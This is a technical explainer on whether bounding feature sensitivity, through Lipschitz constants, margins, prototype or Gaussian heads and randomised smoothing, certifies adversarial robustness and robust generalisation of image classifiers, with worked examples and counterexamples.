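# Does feature-level robustness certify robust generalisation? Proofs, experiments and the role of Lipschitz networks

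## Features, margins and what it means to certify robustness

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which pass the input through a chain of layers, compute one score per class, and output the class with the highest score. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary images and still give a wrong answer when an image is altered by an amount too small to see. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the right answer under these alterations. Researchers can test for it by attacking the network, or they can try to certify it, which means proving that it holds. Many of the proofs start by limiting how much the network's internal representation of an image can change when the image changes slightly.

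### Small changes to an input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image network called GoogLeNet labelled a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, choosing the direction that increased the network's error. The shift is about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, so the new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

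Adversarial changes can make a classifier fail where random noise of the same size almost never would. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Accuracy under random noise is therefore poor evidence of accuracy under worst-case changes.

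To make "small" exact, researchers choose a norm, which measures the length of a change, and a budget ε, the greatest length they allow. The two most common norms are l2 and l-infinity. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so the panda perturbation has an l-infinity norm of 0.007 however many pixels it changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for these images. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget but gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

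Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda result with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, because the small changes all act in the same direction and add up. For an image with 150,000 values and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 per value raises the score by 10.5.

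### Feature map, head and Lipschitz constant

A classifier can be split into a feature map and a head. The feature map turns the input x into a vector of numbers φ(x), the features. The head, often a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class. Szegedy and colleagues took a network that had learned from about 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, kept its features fixed, and trained a car detector on top of the last layer. The detector then failed to recognise slightly altered pictures of cars. Since the head receives only the features, the alterations must have moved the features far enough to change the head's decision.

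That observation is the source of the whole approach: if the features cannot move far, perhaps the decision cannot change. The quantity to control is the feature sensitivity, the largest distance the features can move when the input moves by at most ε:

$$s(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|.$$

One way to bound it at every input at once is through the Lipschitz constant. For a function f this is the smallest number L such that

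$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all inputs }u\text{ and }v.$$

A feature map with Lipschitz constant L has feature sensitivity at most Lε everywhere.

For a linear map f(x) = Wx, with l2 measuring both input and output, L is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, then L = 3, because a step along the first axis triples in length and every other direction is stretched less. L doesn't reflect those smaller factors, even though a step along the second axis shrinks by half. L also depends on the choice of norms, so Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it with separate norms for input and output. For example, the function that adds up n values has constant √n when l2 measures the input and n when l-infinity does.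 A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the two constants are about 55 and 3,072.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the layers of AlexNet, an image network, and found values between 2.75 and 11. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000. AlexNet may never amplify a change by that much, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. The same paper points out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not establish that they exist. A Lipschitz network is one built or trained to have a known bound, usually 1.

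### Margin, certified radius and three accuracies

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the panda picture gets 7.1 for "panda", 4.0 for "gibbon" and less for everything else, the margin is 3.1. A negative margin means a wrong answer. A certified radius is a distance from the input within which the prediction provably does not change. For a network with a known Lipschitz bound, dividing the gap between the two highest scores by a multiple of that bound gives such a radius.

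A large margin does not by itself certify robustness. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times as large, but the Lipschitz constant also grows tenfold, so the predictions and the certified radius stay the same. The certified radius also depends on the method used to prove it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared certificates based on a crude global Lipschitz bound of about 236 with certificates based on bounds valid only near each input. The local bounds gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times as large, with no change in the network's actual robustness.

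Three measures of accuracy follow from these definitions, all for a stated norm and budget ε.

Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and keeps that label under every allowed perturbation. On a finite test set, it is the share of inputs that meet both conditions. Computing this share exactly is impractical for large networks because it requires determining, for each input, whether any of infinitely many perturbations changes the label.

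Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after specified attacks. On one test set the order is always

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{robust accuracy}\le\text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

If a test input counts towards certified accuracy, the model classifies it correctly and a proof rules out any change of prediction within ε, so the input also counts towards robust accuracy. If it counts towards robust accuracy, no perturbation within ε causes a misclassification, so no attack can find one and the input also counts towards empirical robust accuracy. The converses can fail because a loose proof may not establish robustness that exists, and a weak attack may not find a harmful perturbation that exists.

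The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is central to the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The attacker starts at or near the original input and computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the input. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. In adversarial training, each step perturbs the current batch of training inputs with PGD, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. For weights θ, loss ℓ, input x, correct label y and a set S of allowed perturbations δ, the aim is to minimise over θ the expected value of $\max_{\delta\in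 S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$.

Mądry and colleagues described a small value of this objective as a guarantee. It would be one if anyone could compute the maximum exactly, but PGD only searches for it. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that similar attacks would not do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and so provides no guarantee.

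Partly for this reason, evaluators now tend to use several attacks together. AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark, combines two variants of PGD with two other attacks, under fixed settings. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, ran it on CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained in different ways, with these results in per cent:

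| Network | No attack | Under AutoAttack, l2 budget 0.5 | Certified at l2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.95 | 0.28 | none reported |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.99 | 61.88 | none reported |
| Lipschitz bound 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Lipschitz bound 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Lipschitz bound 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |

The Lipschitz networks with bounds 1 and 4 have higher certified accuracy than accuracy under attack, which does not violate the ordering because the two columns use different budgets. The network with bound 4 also has higher certified accuracy than the one with bound 1. A smaller constant therefore does not guarantee larger radii, since the margins may shrink by as large a factor. For the network with bound 128, true robust accuracy on the test set at budget 0.5 could be anywhere from almost zero to 32.76%.

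The adversarially trained network scores best under attack but has no certificate. Brau and colleagues argue, with an example in each direction, that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool but offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, since a formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, it can be certified only against tiny perturbations.

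Here, "not certifiable" means not certifiable at a useful radius. Most standard feed-forward networks have a finite Lipschitz bound, so they have a certified radius above zero wherever one class is clearly ahead. With the AlexNet bound of about 790,000, however, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than 0.00001, which is too small to be useful.

### Three claims under one word

When a paper reports that a method "certifies" robustness, it may be making any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

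The weakest claim a certificate can support is that the prediction at a given input is stable, meaning that no change to the input within distance ε alters it. Proving this requires the network and the input but not the correct label, so a certificate cannot show that the prediction is right. If a network labels an unaltered image of a panda "gibbon" with a certified radius of 0.5, the certificate is still sound, and it proves that the label stays "gibbon" throughout that radius. A classifier that outputs "gibbon" for every image has an unlimited certified radius at every input.

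A stronger claim is that the prediction is both stable and correct, and checking this also requires the label. Test sets include labels, so certified accuracy can count the inputs whose predictions are both correct and stable. Inputs to a deployed classifier usually have no labels, so a user who receives a prediction with a certified radius knows that it is stable within that radius but has to trust that it is correct. The user cannot tell from a certified accuracy of 62% whether a particular input is among that 62%.

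The strongest claim is that robust accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution is at least some stated value, which is what robust generalisation means. A certificate at one image covers only a small neighbourhood of that image, and another photograph of a panda will normally lie far outside it. Extending the guarantee to unseen images requires an additional argument, such as a generalisation bound, about how the sample was drawn and how the classifier depends on that sample.

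Robustness results on training data need careful interpretation because the network has already adapted to those data. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on unseen data. Researchers estimate it with attacks. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from training accuracy under the same attack. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracies, so their difference may be larger or smaller than the true gap. A small measured gap is encouraging, but it is not a certificate in any of the three senses, and it can also occur when the network performs equally badly on both sets.

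Whether feature-level robustness certifies robust generalisation therefore depends on two steps. The first is from features to the prediction on a single input. If moving x by ε can move its features by at most a known distance, must the head keep its prediction? The second is from a finite sample to the population. If the classifier is provably stable and correct on a known share of the sample, what does that imply about inputs outside it?

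## Proofs about one input: from a bound on feature change to a certified radius

A head divides feature space into one region per class, and the prediction is the class whose region contains φ(x). If the features can move at most a distance s, and every point within s of φ(x) lies in the same region, the prediction cannot change. A proof at one input therefore combines an upper bound on how far the features move with a lower bound on the distance from φ(x) to the edge of its region. A Lipschitz constant gives the upper bound. The distance to the edge depends on the head, and several common heads have a formula for it.

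### A linear head on a Lipschitz feature map

Suppose φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in l2, and a linear head gives class k the score $w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ is a weight vector and $b_k$ is a constant. Let y be the class with the highest score at x, let j be any other class, and let $g_j(x)$ be the score of y minus the score of j.

When the input moves from x to x + δ, the constants cancel out and the gap changes by $(w_y-w_j)\cdot(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x))$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

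$$g_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\; g_j(x)-\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\;\ge\; g_j(x)-L\,\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive, and class j cannot overtake class y, as long as

$$\|\delta\|<r_j=\frac{g_j(x)}{L\,\|w_y-w_j\|}.$$

The certified radius is the smallest $r_j$ over all the other classes, which is not always the runner-up's. Suppose L = 1. If the runner-up trails y by 0.3 and its weights lie 0.5 from those of y, it cannot overtake y within a radius of 0.6. If a third class trails by 0.4 but its weights lie 1.4 from those of y, the bound rules it out only within 0.29.

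Suppose L = 1 and the class weight vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Any two are then √2 apart, so an image classified correctly with a margin of 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. Papers often report certified accuracy at budgets of 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282). This image counts towards certified accuracy at the smaller budget but not at the larger one, which would require a margin of about 0.4.

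The radius also shrinks sharply when converted from l2 to l-infinity. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by r gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 55r, so an l2 radius of 0.212 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0038. That is slightly less than one step of an 8-bit pixel, while the usual l-infinity budget is eight steps.

### The same bound for a whole score function

Many papers bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole score function F, head included. The derivation above still works if the scores themselves play the part of features. The "weights" of class k are then a vector with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and any two such vectors are √2 apart. If L is now the constant of F in l2, the certified radius is

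$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Brau and colleagues extend the result to any l_p norm, using the same norm for inputs and scores. The factor √2 becomes $2^{1/q}$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It equals 2 for l-infinity and 1 for l1, the norm that adds up the absolute changes. With L = 1, a margin of 0.3 would give a radius of 0.15 in l-infinity and 0.3 in l1. However, a network's L usually differs between norms, so these figures do not describe a single network.

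The form with separate weights never gives a smaller radius than the whole-function form derived from the same layers, and can give a much larger one. Suppose the features are the input itself and two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The weights are 0.632 apart, so a margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.474. The matrix that holds both weight vectors has a largest singular value of 1.342, so the whole-function form gives 0.3/(1.414 × 1.342), or 0.158, exactly a third as much. The two weight vectors point in similar directions, so a step along their common direction raises both scores together, which contributes to the Lipschitz constant of F but hardly changes the gap between the scores.

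The certificate is tight (equal to the true distance to the decision boundary) only if every inequality in the derivation is an equality. Some change of the input must move the features straight towards the head's boundary, and the feature map must stretch that change by the full factor L all the way there. A linear classifier on the raw input meets both conditions when the separate weights are used, but a deep network usually doesn't. For example, if a score gap with a Lipschitz constant of 1 starts at 0.3 and falls at a rate of 0.5 along the steepest route, the boundary is 0.6 away but the certified radius is only 0.3.

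Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case for two classes. If the score gap is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, then near the boundary the gap equals the signed distance to it. The certificate then equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees only that the gradient's length is at most 1.

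### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like photographs. A certificate at x compares x only with nearby points, so a smaller, local constant can do the same job. It is enough that

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

for every δ within the radius being certified. This is the step that Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use to carry a guarantee from feature space back to input space. Their definition of a local constant fixes x and lets the other point range over all inputs, but their proof uses only points inside the certified ball.

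The inequality must hold over that whole ball. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the feature changes at a rate of 0.1 until the input has moved by 0.1, then at a rate of 10. Suppose also that the head changes its answer once the feature has moved by 0.5. The rate at the starting point would give a radius of 0.5/0.1 = 5. But the feature moves by 0.01 as the input moves the first 0.1, and by the remaining 0.49 as the input moves another 0.049, so the prediction changes at a distance of 0.149.

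A sound method first picks a search radius R and proves a bound L_R on the constant over the ball of radius R around x. It then certifies the smaller of R and d/L_R, where d is the distance in feature space to the head's boundary. With R = 0.1 in this example, L_R is 0.1 and d/L_R is 5, so the certified radius is 0.1. With R = 0.2, the ball includes the steep part, so L_R rises to 10 and the certified radius falls to 0.05. Because a larger R can give a smaller certified radius, it helps to try several values.

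When the bound holds, the gain can be large, as in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Neither the gradient at x nor the largest gradient at a sample of nearby points is such a bound, because the function may be steeper at other nearby points.

### Nearest-prototype heads

A nearest-prototype head stores at least one example for each class, called a prototype, and assigns an input to the class whose prototype is nearest in feature space. Let d₊ be the distance from φ(x) to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the features move by t, the triangle inequality allows d₊ to grow by at most t and d₋ to shrink by at most t. The prediction is therefore safe while t is less than

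$$\tfrac12(d_--d_+),$$

a quantity known as the hypothesis margin. Khan and colleagues' composition theorem states that if the head is robust to feature changes of size ε around φ(x), and φ is locally L-Lipschitz around x, the whole classifier is robust within ε/L of x. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and its proof is two lines long, but it works for any head with a known feature-space radius.

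With L = 1 and prototypes at distances 0.4 and 1.0 from φ(x), the certified radius is 0.3. This radius can also be conservative. The boundary between two prototypes a distance D apart is the plane halfway between them, and the exact distance from φ(x) to that plane is $(d_-^2-d_+^2)/(2D)$. If φ(x) lies on the line segment between the prototypes, D is 1.4 and this distance is 0.3, the same as the hypothesis margin. If D is 0.8, the distance is 0.525.

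Training the feature map to have a smaller L doesn't automatically enlarge ε/L, because the hypothesis margin shrinks as well.

The theorem requires a proven L, but the training method in the same paper doesn't provide one. For each training image, Khan and colleagues drew one neighbour by adding Gaussian noise. They penalised the network whenever the distance between the two feature vectors exceeded L times the distance between the images, with L set to 0.032. By the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit. The average ratio of feature distance to image distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.081. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced violations on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 40%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 78% to 67%. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, the same change reduced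 violations from 98% to 13% and accuracy from 76% to 31%.

Even a violation rate of zero would not prove the bound. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost always has a length of about 2.8. The penalty therefore checks random directions at roughly one distance, while a certificate has to cover the worst direction at every distance up to the radius. The penalty encourages a small L but does not guarantee one, and Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their robustness results as empirical.

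Those results still show how much the head matters. The experiments used two frozen feature maps, one trained with the penalty and one without, and compared three heads on each: the original linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier fitted to have a large margin) and a prototype head. On MNIST, under a PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.20, the prototype head on penalised features kept 53% accuracy, while all three heads on ordinary features fell to nearly zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest l2 change that flips the label. The penalty raised the average change from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for each linear head. The figures 2.93 and 1.79 come from the same features, so feature sensitivity alone cannot explain the difference.

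The evidence is weaker on colour images. On CIFAR-10 the average change for the prototype head was 0.194 with or without the penalty. The paper also contradicts itself about the linear heads on CIFAR-10, reporting clear gains at small budgets in the results section but none in the discussion. Each attack used a single random restart, so stronger attacks might lower all of these scores.

### Gaussian-mixture heads

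A prototype head treats all directions in feature space alike. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use a head that also takes account of the shape of each class. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with mean μ, covariance matrix Σ and class frequency π, and score a feature vector z by

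$$-(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-\log\det\Sigma+2\log\pi.$$

The score is high when z is close to the class mean relative to the class's spread in that direction. Statisticians call this rule quadratic discriminant analysis.

The difference between two such scores is a quadratic function of z, so a step of length t has an effect that is easy to bound. Let m be the gap between the two highest scores. Let 2c be the greatest rate at which any gap between the top class and another can start to fall, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrices $\Sigma_j^{-1}-\Sigma_y^{-1}$, which measures the worst downward curvature. After a step of length t, every gap is at least $m-2ct+\lambda t^2$. If λ is negative, solving for the point where this reaches zero gives the feature-space radius

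$$\frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+|\lambda|\,m}}.$$

If λ is zero or positive, the curvature does not reduce the radius, which is m/(2c). For m = 2 and c = 1, the radius is 1 when λ ≥ 0 and 0.55 when λ = −3. When two classes are equally frequent and both covariance matrices are the identity, m/(2c) is the exact distance from φ(x) to the plane halfway between the two means, as in the prototype example.

This radius follows from algebra, so it holds even if the features are not Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for claims about a population. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the true feature distribution is within ε of the fitted mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), the share of certified points is at most √(ε/2) lower than under the mixture. With a divergence of 0.02, the share could be up to ten percentage points lower. Their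 features passed a normality test for every class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that test examines skewness and tail weight and does not bound the divergence.

Certifying the input requires dividing the whole feature-space radius by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant L. Their proof does this, but the formula in the main theorem multiplies only the square root by L. For m = 2, c = 1, λ = 0 and L = 10, the correct radius is 0.1, but the printed formula gives 0.18.

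The value of L is a more serious problem. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, which samples gradients near x and extrapolates to a likely maximum. They report 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, and certified accuracies of 84.5% at an l2 radius of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, well above the earlier methods in their comparison. But if the estimate of L is too low, the radius is too large. The part of the argument about the head is proved, but these percentages are only estimates of certified accuracy until someone proves an upper bound on the encoder's constant over each ball.

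### Convex heads that certify one class

Some classifiers need protection in only one direction. For example, spammers want a filter to label their email "not spam", but nobody tries to get ordinary mail labelled "spam". For such cases, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues combine a Lipschitz feature map φ with a convex head g in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. The classifier outputs the sensitive class, here "spam", when g(φ(x)) is positive.

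A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. Moving the features therefore cannot lower g by more than the tangent plane at φ(x) predicts, which gives a certified radius of

$$\frac{g(\phi(x))}{L\,\|\nabla g(\phi(x))\|_*}$$

for inputs that the classifier assigns to the sensitive class. Here ∇g is the gradient of g, and the star marks the dual norm, which for l2 is l2 again and for l-infinity is l1. The formula uses the gradient of the head at a single point. For a general function that would be unsafe, as the example with the changing rate showed, but convexity rules out a steeper descent further along.

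The same property explains why only one class gets a certificate, since the tangent plane gives no upper limit on how fast g can rise. For example, if g(z) = z² − 1 with a single feature z, then at z = 3 the value is 8 and the slope is 6. The formula certifies a feature change of 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary at z = 1 is 2. At z = 0 the value is −1, so the classifier outputs the other class, and the slope is zero. A certificate based on that slope would allow any feature change, but the output changes just beyond z = 1.

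To keep g convex, Pfrommer and colleagues use a ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero in each hidden layer, and make the weights between hidden layers non-negative. Their feature map lists x − μ and its absolute value |x − μ|, where μ is the average colour of the dataset, so the head does almost all the learning. The map's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 in l2 and at most 1 in l-infinity, so L is known without estimation. A filter that labels everything as spam has unlimited radii, so the certified radii for the sensitive class must be read together with accuracy on the other class.

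### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

All of these certificates depend on the original network's Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing works with any network, however large that constant, because it builds a new classifier from the network. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel of each copy, runs the original network on every copy, and outputs the most common class.

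Let p(x) be the probability that the original network outputs class y on a noisy copy of x. When the input moves by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and p can fall only as fast as the cloud leaves the set of points labelled y. The worst such set is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Write z(p) for the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. For the half-space, z(p) falls by exactly ‖δ‖/σ, so in general

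$$z(p(x+\delta))\ge z(p(x))-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}.$$

The score z(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in l2. Class y keeps a majority while z(p) stays above zero, so the certified radius is σ·z(p(x)). With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 80% of the noisy votes has a radius of 0.42, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. The exact value of p is unknown, so in practice the certifier counts votes and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies agree, this limit is 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Brau and colleagues see the large number of network evaluations and the remaining chance of error as drawbacks of the method.

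Averaging over noise also gives a Lipschitz bound for features. If every feature vector has length 1, the average of φ over the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, about 0.8/σ, by the same half-space argument. For σ = 0.5 the bound is 1.6, so a linear head with orthonormal weights and a margin of 0.3 on the averaged features would have a certified radius of 0.13.

### Feature-Space Smoothing

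Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive a guarantee on features specific to each input. They measure the agreement between two feature vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Their Gaussian robustness score S(x) is the average cosine similarity between the feature vector of x and those of its noisy copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and halving.

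Because S behaves like the vote share p, the smoothing bound applies to it directly. Within an l2 distance ε of x, the cosine between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the original, unsmoothed features of the clean image is at least the number C that satisfies

$$z\!\left(\frac{1+C}{2}\right)=z(S(x))-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

provided the right-hand side is positive. Solving for ε gives the radius within which any chosen cosine C is guaranteed: σ times the difference between z(S(x)) and z((1 + C)/2). If the average cosine under noise is 0.9, S is 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 the cosine stays at or above 0.5 out to a radius of 0.485.

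Xia and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as the threshold for successful protection of the features, which is loose. Two unit vectors with a cosine of C are √(2 − 2C) apart, so a cosine of 0.5 permits a displacement of 1, the full length of the feature vector, and a rotation of 60 degrees. A clean feature vector with a cosine of 0.9 to its own class direction could end up with a cosine of only 0.07.

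The head has to supply the angle at which the prediction changes. Suppose the score of each class is the cosine between the feature vector and a fixed unit vector for that class. For two classes whose unit vectors have a dot product of ρ, and whose scores differ by g, the prediction is safe as long as the cosine between the clean and perturbed features exceeds

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{g^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

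This is the linear case's distance to the boundary plane, expressed as an angle. With orthonormal class vectors and a margin of 0.3, the features must keep a cosine above 0.977, which means an angle below about 12 degrees. The prediction for an input with an average cosine of 0.9 under noise therefore has no certified radius, even though the input's features have a certified radius of 0.485 at the 0.5 threshold. With a margin of 1.3, a cosine of 0.39 would be enough, and the prediction would have a radius of about 0.56, larger than that of the features.

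Xia and colleagues' measurements show both effects. They added a small denoising network in front of each of three pretrained image encoders and a correction network behind it, then smoothed the encoders with σ = 0.5. The table gives the percentage of test images with each guarantee at an l2 budget of 0.5; the last two columns count only correct answers.

| Encoder | Feature cosine of at least 0.5 | Class, from 50 ImageNet classes | Top caption for an MS COCO photograph |
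|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.2 | 72.6 | 3.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.4 | 81.3 | 7.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 22.0 | 71.3 | none reported |

Xia and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to margins. The 50 classes are well separated, so the features can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Many captions in MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, are similar, so a small rotation of the feature vector can rank the wrong caption first. The classification head also includes a trained layer, which may explain part of its advantage.

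On ImageNet, ordinary randomised smoothing gave almost the same certified accuracy for CLIP, 73.3%. That figure is more secure, because Xia and colleagues computed the radius for ordinary smoothing from a lower confidence limit but the radius for their own method from the estimated score. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the error in that estimate should be small, but a guarantee with a stated confidence would require a lower confidence limit for their method too.

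They also applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a model that writes answers to questions about images. No formula gives the distance from its image features to the point where its answer changes, so they certified only the features and tested the answers with attacks. Under one attack, smoothing raised the share of acceptable image captions from 1% to 65%. That attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, which allows a total change with an l2 length of about 24 in an image of 150,000 values. The feature radii they certified for the three encoders were much smaller, at less than 1.

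## Counterexamples: when stable features do not give a robust classifier

Certifying a classifier at one input requires showing that the features cannot move far enough to change the head's prediction. Work on "robust features" often bounds only how far the features move, or bounds an average over many inputs. Neither bound is enough to prove that a classifier built on the features is robust, as small examples show.

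### Three definitions of a robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function f that turns an input into one number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they call f ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

A useful feature is therefore correlated with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays correlated when an attacker perturbs every input:

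$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma ,$$

where Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still uses a correlation-based definition of this kind.

Both conditions are averages, so they guarantee nothing at any particular input, but they do give a lower bound on robust accuracy over the population. Since f has a mean square of 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the classifier that outputs the sign of f has a robust accuracy of at least γ². For γ = 0.5 this bound is only 25%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50% when the classes are equally common.

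In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) define robust features without using labels. A feature is robust if, for a random input, the probability that some change within ε moves the feature by d or more is at most p. With p = 0.05, the feature moves by less than d on at least 95% of inputs, but the definition does not specify which ones. If the feature is itself a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, and d = 1, an attack within ε can lower its accuracy by at most p. For any other feature, the effect on accuracy depends on the head.

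Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, define a feature map as robust if two numbers are small. The first is the lowest average loss that any head can reach with it on unperturbed inputs. The second is the furthest distance that an attack can move an input's features, averaged over inputs. This average limits how many inputs can have features that move far. If it is 0.02, an attack can move the features by 0.2 or more for at most 10% of inputs.

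However, both numbers can be small for a classifier with no robustness. Suppose a single feature equals 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.02. A head that outputs the sign makes no mistakes on unperturbed images, and the average movement is only 0.02. Yet the attack can give every cat the feature value of a dog, and every dog that of a cat. Zhang and colleagues infer from their definition that attackers can change predictions only through non-robust features. That follows only if the movement is also small compared with the distance between the classes.

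### Stable features without label information

Suppose a feature equals 0 for every image. No attack can change it, so its sensitivity is zero at every budget. But any head gives all images the same label, so with ten equally common classes the accuracy is 10%, with or without an attack.

Garg and colleagues exclude constant features by requiring significant variance across the data. A feature that meets this requirement can still be irrelevant to the label, because their construction uses only the distances between data points. They treat each data point as a node in a graph and join any two points within a distance T of each other. They then give each point i a number $v_i$, choosing the numbers to minimise the sum of $(v_i-v_j)^2$ over all joined pairs. The numbers must add up to 0 and their squares to 1. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which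 is why the features are called "spectral".

If every point moves by at most ε, the distance between two points changes by at most 2ε. Garg and colleagues therefore compare the graphs with thresholds T − 2ε and T + 2ε, marked − and + below. They prove that the whole vector of feature values moves by at most

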